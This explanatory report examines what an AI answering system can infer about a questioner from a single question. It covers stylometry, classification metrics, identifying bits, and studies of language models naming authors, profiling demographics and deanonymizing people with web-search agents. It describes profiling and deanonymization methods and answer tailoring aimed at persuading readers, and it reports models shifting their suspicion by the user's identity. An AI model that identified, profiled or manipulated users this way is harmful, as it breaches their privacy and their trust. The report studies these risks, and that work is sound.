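# What an AI answering system can infer about people from the questions they ask

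## What does an answering system see, and how are guesses about a writer scored?

An answering system is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. The literature often calls it an oracle, the word Nick Bostrom used for it in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the book. Such a system affects the world only through its answers, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) counts among its safety benefits. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) includes everyday question-answering tools such as Wolfram Alpha in this category.

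People reveal something about themselves when they ask an AI system questions. Several fields have separately approached the questions of how much a system could learn this way and whether that knowledge would help it influence the person who reads the answer. Stylometry measures writing style, mainly to identify who wrote a text. Author profiling infers a writer's characteristics, such as age, from text. Researchers who study personality and persuasion have run their own experiments. Much of this work uses essays, social media posts or interviews, which usually reveal more than a question does.

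### What reaches the system

In the simplest setting, the system receives text and returns an answer. It has no camera, voice recording, account data or web search. The questioner is whoever wrote the question, though someone else may read the answer.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, came close to this setting. They gave language models a single text, with no web access, tools, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing, and asked who had written it. In an early run, a coding tool built on the model Claude quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. To keep account data out, the team sent nearly all its queries through a plain programming interface. Even without web access, a model still has whatever it learned during training about named people and how they write.

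The texts in that study were peer reviews, stories, research papers and Reddit comments. Questions tend to be shorter. In the customer-service traffic behind *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the customers' text had a median length of 19 words, and about a quarter of the conversations contained a single customer message. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ThoughtTrace* that more than 60% of the conversations in two public collections of chatbot logs consisted of one message and one reply. Conversation length also varies by product. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives a median of one exchange on the AI search service Perplexity and three on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The best model that Desai and colleagues tested was more successful with longer texts, naming the author of 4 of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of 30 stories over 4,000.

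### Three sources of evidence

Take an invented question of 33 words:

> I'm a nurse on nights. Why has my landlord stopped answering my texts about the boiler, and how do I get him to sort it before the baby comes without having a row?

The writer states two things, an occupation and a shift. A system that could use only statements would stop there.

The writer also implies much more, partly through presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted rather than asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists words and constructions that trigger it, among them "stop", "before" and definite phrases such as "the baby". From these a system can gather that the writer has a landlord and so probably rents, that the landlord used to reply, and that a baby is on the way. Presuppositions usually survive when a sentence becomes a question, and ordinary implications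 do not, so a person who asserts nothing can still reveal a fair number of facts. In the encyclopedia's example, "It's the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" both take it for granted that there is a knave, but only the statement commits the speaker to the view that the knave did something illegal. Potts gives a starker example in a handout for a Stanford linguistics course: someone who asks "Why did you murder Prof. Jones?" is asking for the reasons and presupposes the murder.

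The wording of a question can also reveal what the writer believes. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) presents templates that express the same claim with increasing acceptance, from "Is it true that", through "It seems reasonable to me that", to a demand for text that establishes the claim as undeniable fact. The neutral question gives little evidence of what the questioner thinks, and the demand gives more, although a student preparing for a debate might write it too.

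Other implications rest on guesses about people, not on grammar. The wish to avoid a row may point to someone who dislikes conflict, or to someone who cannot risk losing the flat. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a confidence scale in its instructions to a language model for extracting facts about users. Explicit or very clear attributes get 0.9 or more, clearly implied ones 0.6 to 0.89, weakly implied ones 0.3 to 0.59, and anything lower is speculation. On that scale the job belongs at the top, the baby in the "clearly implied" band and the dislike of conflict in the weak one. These bands are only instructions, so somebody has to check whether guesses marked 0.6 are right six times in ten. When Desai and colleagues checked their best model on recent public texts, its stated confidence averaged 17%, but it was right 27% of the time.

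"Sort it" and "having a row" suggest a British writer, and the punctuation is conventional. Millions of people write like this, so the wording narrows down who the writer might be but doesn't identify them.

All three sources can work together. One text in the study by Desai and colleagues was a review for the journal *Nature Sustainability*. Its writer claimed to be "primarily a wellbeing researcher", read the evidence on national income and happiness as only a specialist would, and used British spelling with faintly non-native syntax. The model identified the writer correctly. In its explanation, the specialist reading of the evidence left a few candidates, and the spelling and phrasing ruled out most of them. A model's explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its answer, but the clues cited in this one were in the text.

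To find out what implication and style contribute, researchers have to remove what users say outright about themselves. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, did this with the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used a language model to flag messages in which users stated their age, gender, religion or similar details, dropped those messages, and had the same model guess age, gender and country from the rest. The model worked from whole histories rather than single questions, but the results are good worked examples for the scores below.

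### From a question to an effect

A system might infer five rough kinds of things about a writer: identity, circumstances, beliefs, lasting traits and passing states. Identity means which person wrote the question. Circumstances include work, housing, health and family. Lasting traits are dispositions such as the Big Five, the standard five personality traits, and passing states are conditions like fear, fatigue or haste.

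Researchers cannot check all of these equally well. A guessed name is either right or wrong, and a survey can usually establish someone's occupation. Personality is measured with questionnaires, whose scores have errors of their own. A passing state may end before anyone asks about it and may leave no trace in the text. Jin and colleagues had 1,058 people write down their unspoken reasons as they chatted with an AI system. One participant asked a seemingly generic question about preparing for a trip, but their private note showed that they were anxious and had little experience of international travel. Leading models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation.

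An inference from a question influences the reader only if the system changes its answer because of it and the new answer has a different effect on the reader. Choosing content or wording to suit a particular reader is called tailoring. In the nurse's case, a system that inferred a dislike of conflict might offer a polite template letter instead of advice to confront the landlord, and the nurse might send the letter or ignore it.

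Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose an answer fitted to the right trait persuades 5 more readers in every 100, and one fitted to the wrong trait makes no difference. A system that guesses the trait correctly for 60% of readers then persuades 3 more in every 100. If answers fitted to the wrong trait instead persuade 5 fewer readers in every 100, the overall gain falls to 1. A system can therefore score impressively at guessing traits and still have a very small effect on how many readers are persuaded.

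### Scoring a guess

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right. It can't be interpreted without the base rate, which is how common each characteristic is among the people being studied. In Zaman and Garimella's data, 697 of the 1,057 users were men, so a program that always answered "man" would score 66%. The language model's results work out to about 76%, so reading the histories added about ten percentage points, a real gain but smaller than the 76% alone suggests. Opitz (2024) explains in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that accuracy depends on the class frequencies of the particular dataset. In the simulations in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024), accuracy became more distorted the more one of two classes outnumbered the other.

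The number of classes matters as well. An accuracy of 60% can be anything from respectable to useless:

| Groups | Accuracy from always naming the commonest group | What 60% accuracy amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Two, split 50/50 | 50% | A fifth of the errors gone |
| Two, split 70/30 | 70% | Worse than ignoring the text |
| Three of equal size | 33% | Two fifths of the errors gone |
| Three, split 60/20/20 | 60% | No gain |

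Precision and recall measure performance on one group at a time. Precision is the share of the system's guesses for that group that are right, and recall is the share of the group's members that the system finds. For women, Zaman and Garimella report a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.50. The model found about 180 of the 360 women. It labelled about 237 people female, and about 57 of them were men.

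When a characteristic is rare, these scores can differ greatly from accuracy. If 20 of 1,000 questioners are recently bereaved, a system that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will find 16 of the 20 and raise 49 false alarms. Its recall is 0.80 but its precision is only 0.25, so about three in four flags are wrong. Its accuracy is nearly 95%, but a system that never flagged anyone would reach 98%.

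F1 combines the two scores into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is lower than the ordinary average when precision and recall differ. A precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 average 0.55 but give an F1 of 0.18. In the ChatGPT histories, F1 is 0.61 for the women and 0.84 for the men.

Researchers average the two groups' F1 scores to get a single figure. The macro average counts every group equally and gives about 0.73 here. The weighted average counts each group by its size and gives 0.76, the figure Zaman and Garimella report. Always answering "man" would give a weighted average of 0.52. Opitz shows that random guessing can reach a macro F1 of at most 1 divided by the number of classes, so 0.50 with two and 0.33 with three. He also warns that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas, whose results can differ by as much as 0.5. Weighting can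 hide a total failure on some groups. The model's weighted F1 for age was 0.51, although it correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

Personality scores and other quantities that vary by degree need a different measure, the correlation, written r. It is 1 when inferred scores follow measured ones perfectly, 0 when they do not follow them at all, and negative when one goes down as the other goes up. If five people have measured scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, inferred scores of 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 give r = 0.8, and inferred scores of 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3 give r = 0.3. Desai and colleagues found r = 0.94 between the general ability of 61 models and their accuracy at telling human from AI writing, and r = −0.36 between a model remarking on a review's layout and naming the right reviewer.

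A correlation can be converted into something like accuracy. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a system with r = 0.3 correctly guesses whether a person is above or below average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With r = 0.8, it is right about 80% of the time.

### Counting in bits

The useful unit for measuring how much a fact identifies someone is the bit, which halves the number of people who might have written the question. A fact that is true of a proportion p of people carries −log₂(p) bits, so rarer facts reveal more. In examples from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, a star sign carries 3.58 bits and a birthday 8.51. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33 bits, while singling out one among 20 colleagues takes about 4.3. A fact that is true of one person in 20 may therefore be enough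 for a manager who knows the question came from the ward to identify the nurse, though it would leave 400 million candidates worldwide.

Five facts that are each true of one person in a hundred add up to 33 bits if they are independent, but they seldom are. EFF points out that a star sign adds nothing once the birthday is known. Similarly, working nights adds less information about someone already known to be a nurse. Uncertain guesses also provide far less information than facts. Knowing for certain which half of an evenly divided population a person belongs to provides one bit, while a guess that is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03 bits.

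The figure of 33 bits is only a rough guide to how much information it takes to identify anyone alive, though *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a retrospective on re-identification research, treats it as sufficient. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) object that the rule assumes evenly spread data, when some people share their characteristics with many others and some with nobody. Across 400 datasets, predictions from entropy alone had errors about eleven times as large as those of a model that also accounted for this unevenness. Their method makes it possible to forecast how well a technique that works in a small group will work in a larger one. For example, they forecast that a technique that identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000 would identify only about 21%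 in a pool of 10,000.

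## Can a question name the person who wrote it?

A questioner's name is the hardest thing for a system to infer and, for some people, the most useful to have. Scholars were working out who wrote unsigned texts long before chatbots existed, mostly by counting words.

### Counting common words

Words such as "the", "and" and "but" appear in texts on any subject, and writers choose them with little thought, so how often they appear reflects habit more than subject. The best-known use of this is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under one pen name in 1787 and 1788. Historians disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison had written twelve of them. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison hardly ever did. The counts for this and other common words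 favoured Madison for all twelve.

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a simpler measure, Delta. The analyst first counts the commonest words in a collection of texts by many authors. For each word this gives an average rate, m, and a standard deviation, s, which measures how much the rate usually varies from text to text. The next step is to restate each rate f, in the unsigned text and in each candidate's known writing, as a distance from the average in units of that usual variation:

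z = (f − m) / s

Finally, for a list of n words, the analyst averages the gaps between the unsigned text T and a candidate A, ignoring plus and minus signs:

Delta(T, A) = (|z₁(T) − z₁(A)| + … + |zₙ(T) − zₙ(A)|) / n

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the best guess. Here is an invented case with three words and two candidates. Rates are per thousand words, with z in brackets.

| Word | Average rate (m) | Standard deviation (s) | Unsigned text | Author A | Author B |
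|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 65 (0.5) | 55 (−0.5) | 66 (0.6) |
| and | 28 | 4 | 24 (−1.0) | 26 (−0.5) | 30 (0.5) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6.5 (1.5) | 6 (1.0) | 4.5 (−0.5) |

For author A the gaps are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, so Delta is 2.0 / 3, or 0.67. For author B they are 0.1, 1.5 and 2.0, so Delta is 3.6 / 3, or 1.2, and A is the better match. Without standardising, an analyst would have named B, because the raw rates differ by a total of 12.5 for A and 9 for B. The word "the" is so common that its raw difference outweighs those of the other two words.

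Real studies use far more words, and they need long texts. The nurse's question about the boiler in the previous section has 33 words, none of them "but". With the averages above, that gives "but" a score of −5. Adding one "but" would raise the rate to 29 per thousand and the score to about 24. A text that short can't produce any value in between, so the score is mostly noise.

Delta also requires a list of candidates and samples of their writing. In 2012, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues used a list of 100,000 bloggers and compared their posts on many features besides common words. They picked the right blogger about a fifth of the time. But the right blogger was still on the list, and the researchers had other posts by the same person.

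### One text and no list

A large language model may already have learned from samples of a person's writing during training. Desai and colleagues tested how well models could identify writers this way. One of the team, Hal Daumé III, had been programme co-chair of the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and had access to 15,136 of its reviews, by 3,342 reviewers. The conference had never published the reviews or said who wrote them, so no model could have memorised who wrote each one.

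Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, did so for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. A name counted as correct even if the first name was abbreviated or a middle name was missing. With exact matching, Fable 5.2's score drops to 50%.

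A conference review is an easy case in one respect, because it is plainly about machine learning research and only thousands of people might have written it. Identifying one of 3,342 reviewers takes 11.7 bits of information, compared with about 33 to identify one person among everyone alive. The models did not have the list of reviewers, but they could infer roughly what sort of person would be on it.

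Reddit comments are closer to questions. Desai and colleagues collected 1,258 comments, all newer than the models' training data, from 860 accounts. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of them. Its accuracy was 79% in a forum about the C++ programming language and 13% in one where people put questions to anthropologists. Accuracy was also higher for people who posted often. The model was right about 69% of comments from people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, 13% from those with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% from those with none.

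A system that usually guesses wrong can still be useful to its operator if its confidence separates the good guesses from the bad. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An operator who kept only those answers would get about 22 correct names and 3 wrong ones from every 100 texts. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong names given with a confidence of 80% or above. The figure for DeepSeek was 5.1%, although it named far fewer people correctly, so stated confidence is not equally reliable across models.

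To test how much of this depends on style and how much on knowledge of who works on what, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 varying amounts of information about each of 34 new papers on language processing that a detector had classed as human-written. Given five keywords on the topic, the model named one of the authors for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text.

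The comparison is imperfect because the instructions differed. For the keywords and the abstract, the model was told to name two researchers who work on the problem and that the question was not who wrote the paper. For the full text, it was told to name the author. An abstract also contains some of its author's phrasing. Still, the gap between 12% and 53% suggests that the combination of claims in a text identifies its author far better than the general subject does. References also help. Of 1,559 published journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those, against 17% of the rest.

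By this measure, most questions look more like the five keywords than the abstract. "Landlord, boiler, night shift, baby" is a topic that a great many people share. Far fewer people would ask about an unpublished proof or a rare piece of laboratory equipment.

### Short texts

In the collection that Desai and colleagues used, Fable 5.2 named the writers of the longest stories about three times as often as those of the shortest. Even the shortest story had 181 words, more than five times as many as the nurse's question. Length showed a similar pattern in a set of private reviews that several researchers contributed. The model named the writers of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, the much shorter notes in which a senior reviewer sums up the others' opinions. However, only two people wrote the meta-reviews, so length may not fully explain the difference.

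The best evidence on texts as short as questions comes from *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026), which tests 50 systems on writing in ten languages. The systems match texts by the same author but do not have to name the author. In one task, a system takes one of 21,002 texts and ranks 21,808 others by similarity. It succeeds if a text by the same author is among the top five. In a second task, the system decides whether two texts have the same author. This task is scored by the equal error rate, which is the rate of mistakes when the system wrongly matches texts by different authors as often as it wrongly separates texts by the same one. Text length is given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

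| Length of text | Best success rate in the top five | Lowest equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tokens | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| 11–100 tokens | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| 101–500 tokens | 43.9% | 6.0% |
| Over 500 tokens | 54.3% | 4.8% |

The nurse's question would fall in the second row. Five random picks from a pool that size would almost never include the right author, so 22% is far above chance, and these systems had no special training for the task. But at an error rate of 7.8%, a system that compared one question with all 21,808 candidates would wrongly match it to about 1,700 of them.

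Genre mattered even more than length. The best success rate was 84% for research papers and 68% for question-and-answer posts, but only 12% for product reviews and 9% for media reviews. Subject matter may explain part of the figure for question-and-answer posts, because people often return to the same subjects on such sites, and a system can match two posts on subject alone. Huang and colleagues also warn that language, genre and length overlap in their data, so differences between groups may partly reflect where the texts came from.

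### Familiar writers

The other limit is how much information the model already has about the writer. Desai and colleagues measured this by giving a model only a name or username and asking it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but it correctly named the writer of about 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings predicted which accounts it could identify better than the number of recent posts did. Given one account the model could identify and one it couldn't, ranking them by familiarity put the identifiable account first 89% of the time, compared with 78% for ranking by number of recent posts.

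The gap between well-known and little-known writers was largest in fiction. Fable 5.2 identified the writer for every story by someone with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but for only 4% of stories by people with no profile there.

More computation can partly make up for a model's slight familiarity with an account. When Desai and colleagues raised Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting, accuracy on slightly familiar Reddit accounts rose from 8% to 38%. There were only 19 such accounts, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Accuracy stayed just below 90% for the most familiar accounts and rose from zero to 8% for completely unfamiliar ones.

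The journalist Kelsey Piper found the same divide in April 2026, as she describes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave Claude Opus 4.7 125 words from an unpublished column, and it named her. It also identified her as the author of a progress report on a student, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It failed to identify her friends who publish little under their own names when she gave it passages they had written. Several of its wrong guesses were mutual friends, and one was Piper herself.

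A reader objected that the model might favour Piper's name because she is known for playing this guessing game with new models. Her friends' results give the objection some support. A model that suggests Piper whenever a text sounds like her circle will seem uncannily accurate when Piper tests it. The objection applies less to the larger study because it covers thousands of writers and counts wrong guesses as well as right ones.

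A model that knows nothing about the candidates has almost no basis for choosing among them. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, gave three small open models a blog post and a list of labels that stood for its possible authors. With three labels, the best model was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. With fifteen, it was right 8.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance.

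Most questioners have little public writing for a model to learn from, so it is unlikely to recognise them by their style. The content of their questions could still identify them.

### What search queries gave away in 2006

In August 2006 the internet company AOL put the searches of 658,000 subscribers on its research site, according to UPI's *AOL snafu disrupts Georgia woman's life* (2006). The release held about 20 million queries. AOL had replaced each subscriber's name with a number.

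AOL subscriber No. 4417749 made hundreds of searches over three months, including "numb fingers" and "60 single men". Those two could have come from almost anyone, but the subscriber also searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision of Gwinnett County. The *New York Times* soon used these clues to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. When a reporter read her part of the list, she said, "Those are my searches." The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted this passage in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006).

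The reporters identified the searcher from a town, a neighbourhood and a surname. These are facts about the person's circumstances rather than writing style, of which search queries have hardly any. The reporters also needed AOL's number to know that the same person had made all the searches. A system that receives each question with nothing to connect it to the last would not have had that link.

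Arnold is also a single case. Her story proves that queries alone can expose someone, but we can't tell from it how many of the other 658,000 subscribers a determined reporter could have found. Some presumably never searched for their own neighbourhood or relatives.

### Models that can search the web

Language models can now do much of the reporters' work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents web access and descriptions of people drawn from what those people had written or said. Each attempt to identify someone cost between one and four dollars.

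One of their tests drew on 125 interviews that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. In these interviews, an AI asked scientists how they used AI in their research. The team ran its agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past work. The agent named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, and gave no name for the other 22. The team had no official answer key, so it checked the matches by hand, and it says the true success rate is uncertain.

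These scientists were answering questions at length about their own projects, and a description of a finished project can lead directly to a published paper. Someone who asks how to fix a boiler gives a search engine much less to look for. But the scientists do resemble specialists who ask about an unusual problem and explain it in detail to get a useful answer.

The agent did better with richer material. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, summarised their posts, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. As the team acknowledges, people who disclose their identity are probably easier to find than people who hide it, so the rate for pseudonymous accounts in general is likely to be lower.

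In larger experiments, the team divided the task into four stages. A model first extracts details that might identify the person. A search then finds similar profiles in a large set, a model reasons about which of the top candidates fits best, and a confidence score determines whether to give a name or abstain. When the team matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, the reasoning stage raised the share of users found from 4.4% to 45.1%, with 99% of the matches correct in both cases.

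An answering system without web access can't do any of this directly, but its answers could help someone else do it, because the first stage only requires reading the text.

### Real chatbot prompts

None of the tests so far used ordinary questions to a chatbot. Pham, Sheils and colleagues describe *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (September 2026) as the first empirical study of whether real prompts can be traced to their authors. They imagined a company that has a user's earlier conversations and receives new ones through a service that hides the sender, and asked whether the company could tell that both came from the same person.

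The team used two public collections. WildChat contains general conversations with OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat contains software developers' instructions to coding agents. The user's side of a conversation had a median length of 45 words in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat, compared with 335 words for a post in the 2012 study of bloggers. For the main attack, the team converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content and looked for the closest conversation by a known user.

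Any such attack needs a threshold for how close a match must be. At a threshold that wrongly matched 10% of the users with no history on file, the attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of the about 30 known users in SWE-Chat, and for roughly 10% of the known users in WildChat, who numbered between about 500 and 1,500. Random guessing did so for at most 5% of known users in SWE-Chat and 1% in WildChat.

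Matching users in WildChat worked well above chance but would be a poor way to identify anybody. If there were as many strangers as known users, the company would link about as many strangers to the wrong person as known users to the right one. The developers were easier to trace, presumably because they kept returning to the same projects. Pham and colleagues had removed usernames, web addresses, file paths and project names, but the work itself remained in the prompts. Matching tended to be harder when more time had passed between the old and new conversations, and it was generally easier when the conversations were longer.

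This attack connects a person to their own past, so it works only if there is a record of that past. However, nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model could name a complete stranger from one question. Desai and colleagues tested six kinds of text, but not chatbot questions. Their results for short stories, bare topics and rarely used Reddit accounts suggest that a model would very rarely name someone with little public writing from an everyday question. The rate could be substantial for a prolific writer who asks a long question about a favourite subject.

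### What a name would add

A system may also get the name directly, from a signature or an email address. How much it can learn from the name depends on what it already knows about that person. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 users' names and occupations and had each user ask what it knew about them. It recalled specific public achievements for 61 to 71% of the famous users. When it had only an email address, it was less sure who the user was.

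If a model can name someone who has published essays for years, it could therefore draw on hundreds of thousands of words of evidence about their opinions, interests and ways of arguing, rather than just the 33 words of their question. A username would be as useful as a legal name if the model has learned what the account has posted, and sometimes it has learned a good deal. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only usernames and forum names and had it write comments in each person's style. For 74 of the 166 accounts that it had learned a lot about and had identified from real comments, it later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the person it was imitating.

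Knowing who is asking can also change how a model responds, though the changes measured so far are small. Zhong and colleagues compared 280 identities on tasks where the user's identity should not have mattered. When the user appeared to be a well-known figure in AI, Claude marked other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10 and was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said it would. Individual names had larger effects. On borderline requests, Claude was 7 percentage points less likely than usual to be suspicious of one researcher and 14 percentage points more likely to be suspicious of another. Celebrities from outside AI had almost no effect on Claude's confidence in its own behaviour, so fame alone does not explain the drop in confidence. None of the tasks measured whether the model chose arguments to suit the person.

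The people a model can recognise from their writing are mostly those it has the most information about, since recognition and information both depend on a large public record. The nurse's name would add very little if the nurse had never published anything. A mistaken identification could make the system's picture of a questioner less accurate than no identification. If a model mistook one of Piper's friends for Piper, it would attribute to the friend years of published opinions that the friend may not share.

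## What do questions reveal about a person's circumstances and beliefs?

Most people have published too little for a model to recognise their writing, but it can still guess their age, where they live and their source of income. It can also guess their beliefs, though people seldom state these when asking for help.

### Facts about a stranger

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the test that much later work builds on, using models that are now several generations old. They collected about eleven comments from each of 520 Reddit users and asked nine language models to guess eight facts about each person. The best model, GPT-4, was right 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses.

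A small detail can reveal where someone lives. In an example written to resemble real comments, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at one junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

The 85% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users for the right answers. Members of the team read the comments, wrote down whatever they could work out, and scored the models only on facts of which they were at least "quite certain". They had also picked comments from 381 forums where personal details were likely to turn up. Even so, the readers supplied a usable answer for only 1,066 of 4,160 possible facts (eight for each of 520 people), or about a quarter.

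| Fact | Profiles with a usable answer, out of 520 | GPT-4's accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 (54%) | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 (45%) | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 (32%) | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 (23%) | 78.3% |
| Education | 115 (22%) | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 (14%) | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 (8%) | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 (8%) | 62.5% |

GPT-4 identified people's birthplaces with over 90% accuracy, but this was measured only on the one in twelve profiles where a human reader could identify them too. Its accuracy on the other profiles is unknown.

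Zaman and Garimella avoided this problem by having people report their own details. In their collection of donated ChatGPT histories, the model did only moderately well on gender and poorly on age. It did much better on country, identifying the right one for 81% of users from a full history and for 59% from the first twentieth of one. Language helped, since Portuguese suggests Brazil. The donors had sent an average of roughly a thousand messages each, so a twentieth of a history is about fifty questions and requests.

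Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found that they repeatedly linked technical questions with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with the United States, and up-to-date interests with youth. The model's errors were consistent with these associations. It misclassified nearly half the women as men, but few of the men as women. It correctly identified three quarters of the Nigerians and just over half of the Pakistanis. It named a country outside the four in the study 124 times, and 113 of those answers were the United States or Britain.

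The instructions are partly to blame, because they required the model to pick a gender and an age group and gave it no way to decline. *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses stricter instructions that forbid guessing from stereotypes, allow indirect clues only if they are concrete and clearly about the user, and require the answer "Unknown" when the texts do not support an inference. A system working under rules like these would leave many blanks for someone who had asked only one or two questions, but an operator might prefer blanks to profiles that label half the women as men.

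### What searches showed first

Search companies faced this problem long before chatbot companies did, and with even shorter texts. *Demographic differences in search engine use with implications for cohort selection* (2018) reports that two early studies found that the subjects people search for vary with age and gender. It also notes that queries are short and often incomplete. In 2010, Weber and Castillo used Yahoo queries to infer searchers' gender, income and ethnicity, according to *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors* (2017).

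*Privacy in Targeted Advertising* (2020) describes another project, which used models trained on Facebook "likes" to predict searchers' age, gender, religion and political views. A "like" has no grammar or writing style, so if what a model learns from likes carries over to queries, the useful information in a query must be largely its subject.

Zaman and Garimella could compare searches with conversations directly because 212 of their Indian participants also donated their Google and YouTube histories. The scores below are weighted F1.

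| | ChatGPT history | Google searches | YouTube searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Vote in the 2024 election | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

These scores are less impressive given the base rates. Of the 212 people, 174 were men, so always answering "man" would score 0.74 for gender. About four in five Indians are Hindu. If the donors matched the country, always answering "Hindu" would score about 0.71 for religion, the same as the model scored from the ChatGPT histories. The model's YouTube score of 0.83 seems more impressive, and it was higher because people search YouTube for prayers, rituals and translations of scripture.

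The model's most instructive errors were about income. It classified students who looked up expensive goods or professional certificates as high earners, and well-off people who searched for ordinary things as middle earners. Both groups had searched for what they were curious about or needed that day, but the model treated their searches as evidence of their income.

### A single question

All the evidence so far depends on many texts from each person. The closest thing to a test on a single question comes from *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026). The paper describes a method that lets a small model on the user's device adapt a large model's answers without sending the user's history to the company that runs the large model. To find out how much their method leaked, Salemi and Zamani first had to measure how much the company could learn from the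 question alone.

One study used 200 questions that people had posted on subjects such as art, personal development and society. For each question, a model read the same person's earlier questions and extracted one attribute (an occupation, religion, interest, location, nationality or political leaning). It also generated plausible wrong values, and people checked the results. An attacking model, GPT-4.2, then received the new question with an unpersonalised answer to it and tried to pick the correct value from five options. It succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

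That is a lot to infer from one question, but the test made the attacker's task easier. The earlier questions were already known to reveal the attribute, and the attacker had only five options to choose from. Some of the attributes were interests, and a person's next question is quite likely to be about one of their interests. Salemi and Zamani also compare their result only with random picking, which would be right 20% of the time. An attacker who ignored the question and always chose the most common nationality or religion on the list would probably do better than that. A fairer estimate of what the question itself contributes would be below 35 percentage points.

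When the team had a model paraphrase each question before the attacker saw it, the attacker did about as well, so the clues were in the content of the questions and not the wording. In a separate test, GPT-4.2 had to match a question to its writer's profile among five. It was right nearly every time when the team picked the other four profiles at random, since a question about restoring harpsichords, for example, separates its writer from almost everyone except other people who restore harpsichords. When the five had similar interests, it was right on 45 of 200 questions (22.5%), and chance alone would give about 40.

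### How a question carries a belief

An answering system can infer a person's circumstances mostly from what they ask about. The wording of a question can also show what the person already believes, and linguists and philosophers have studied how.

The question "Why did the policy fail?" presupposes that the policy failed. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger pointed out in 1966 that a why-question has a correct answer only if its presupposition is true, so anyone who offers a reason treats the claim as true. "Did the policy fail?" leaves open whether it failed, and "Why do people say the policy failed?" presupposes only that people say it.

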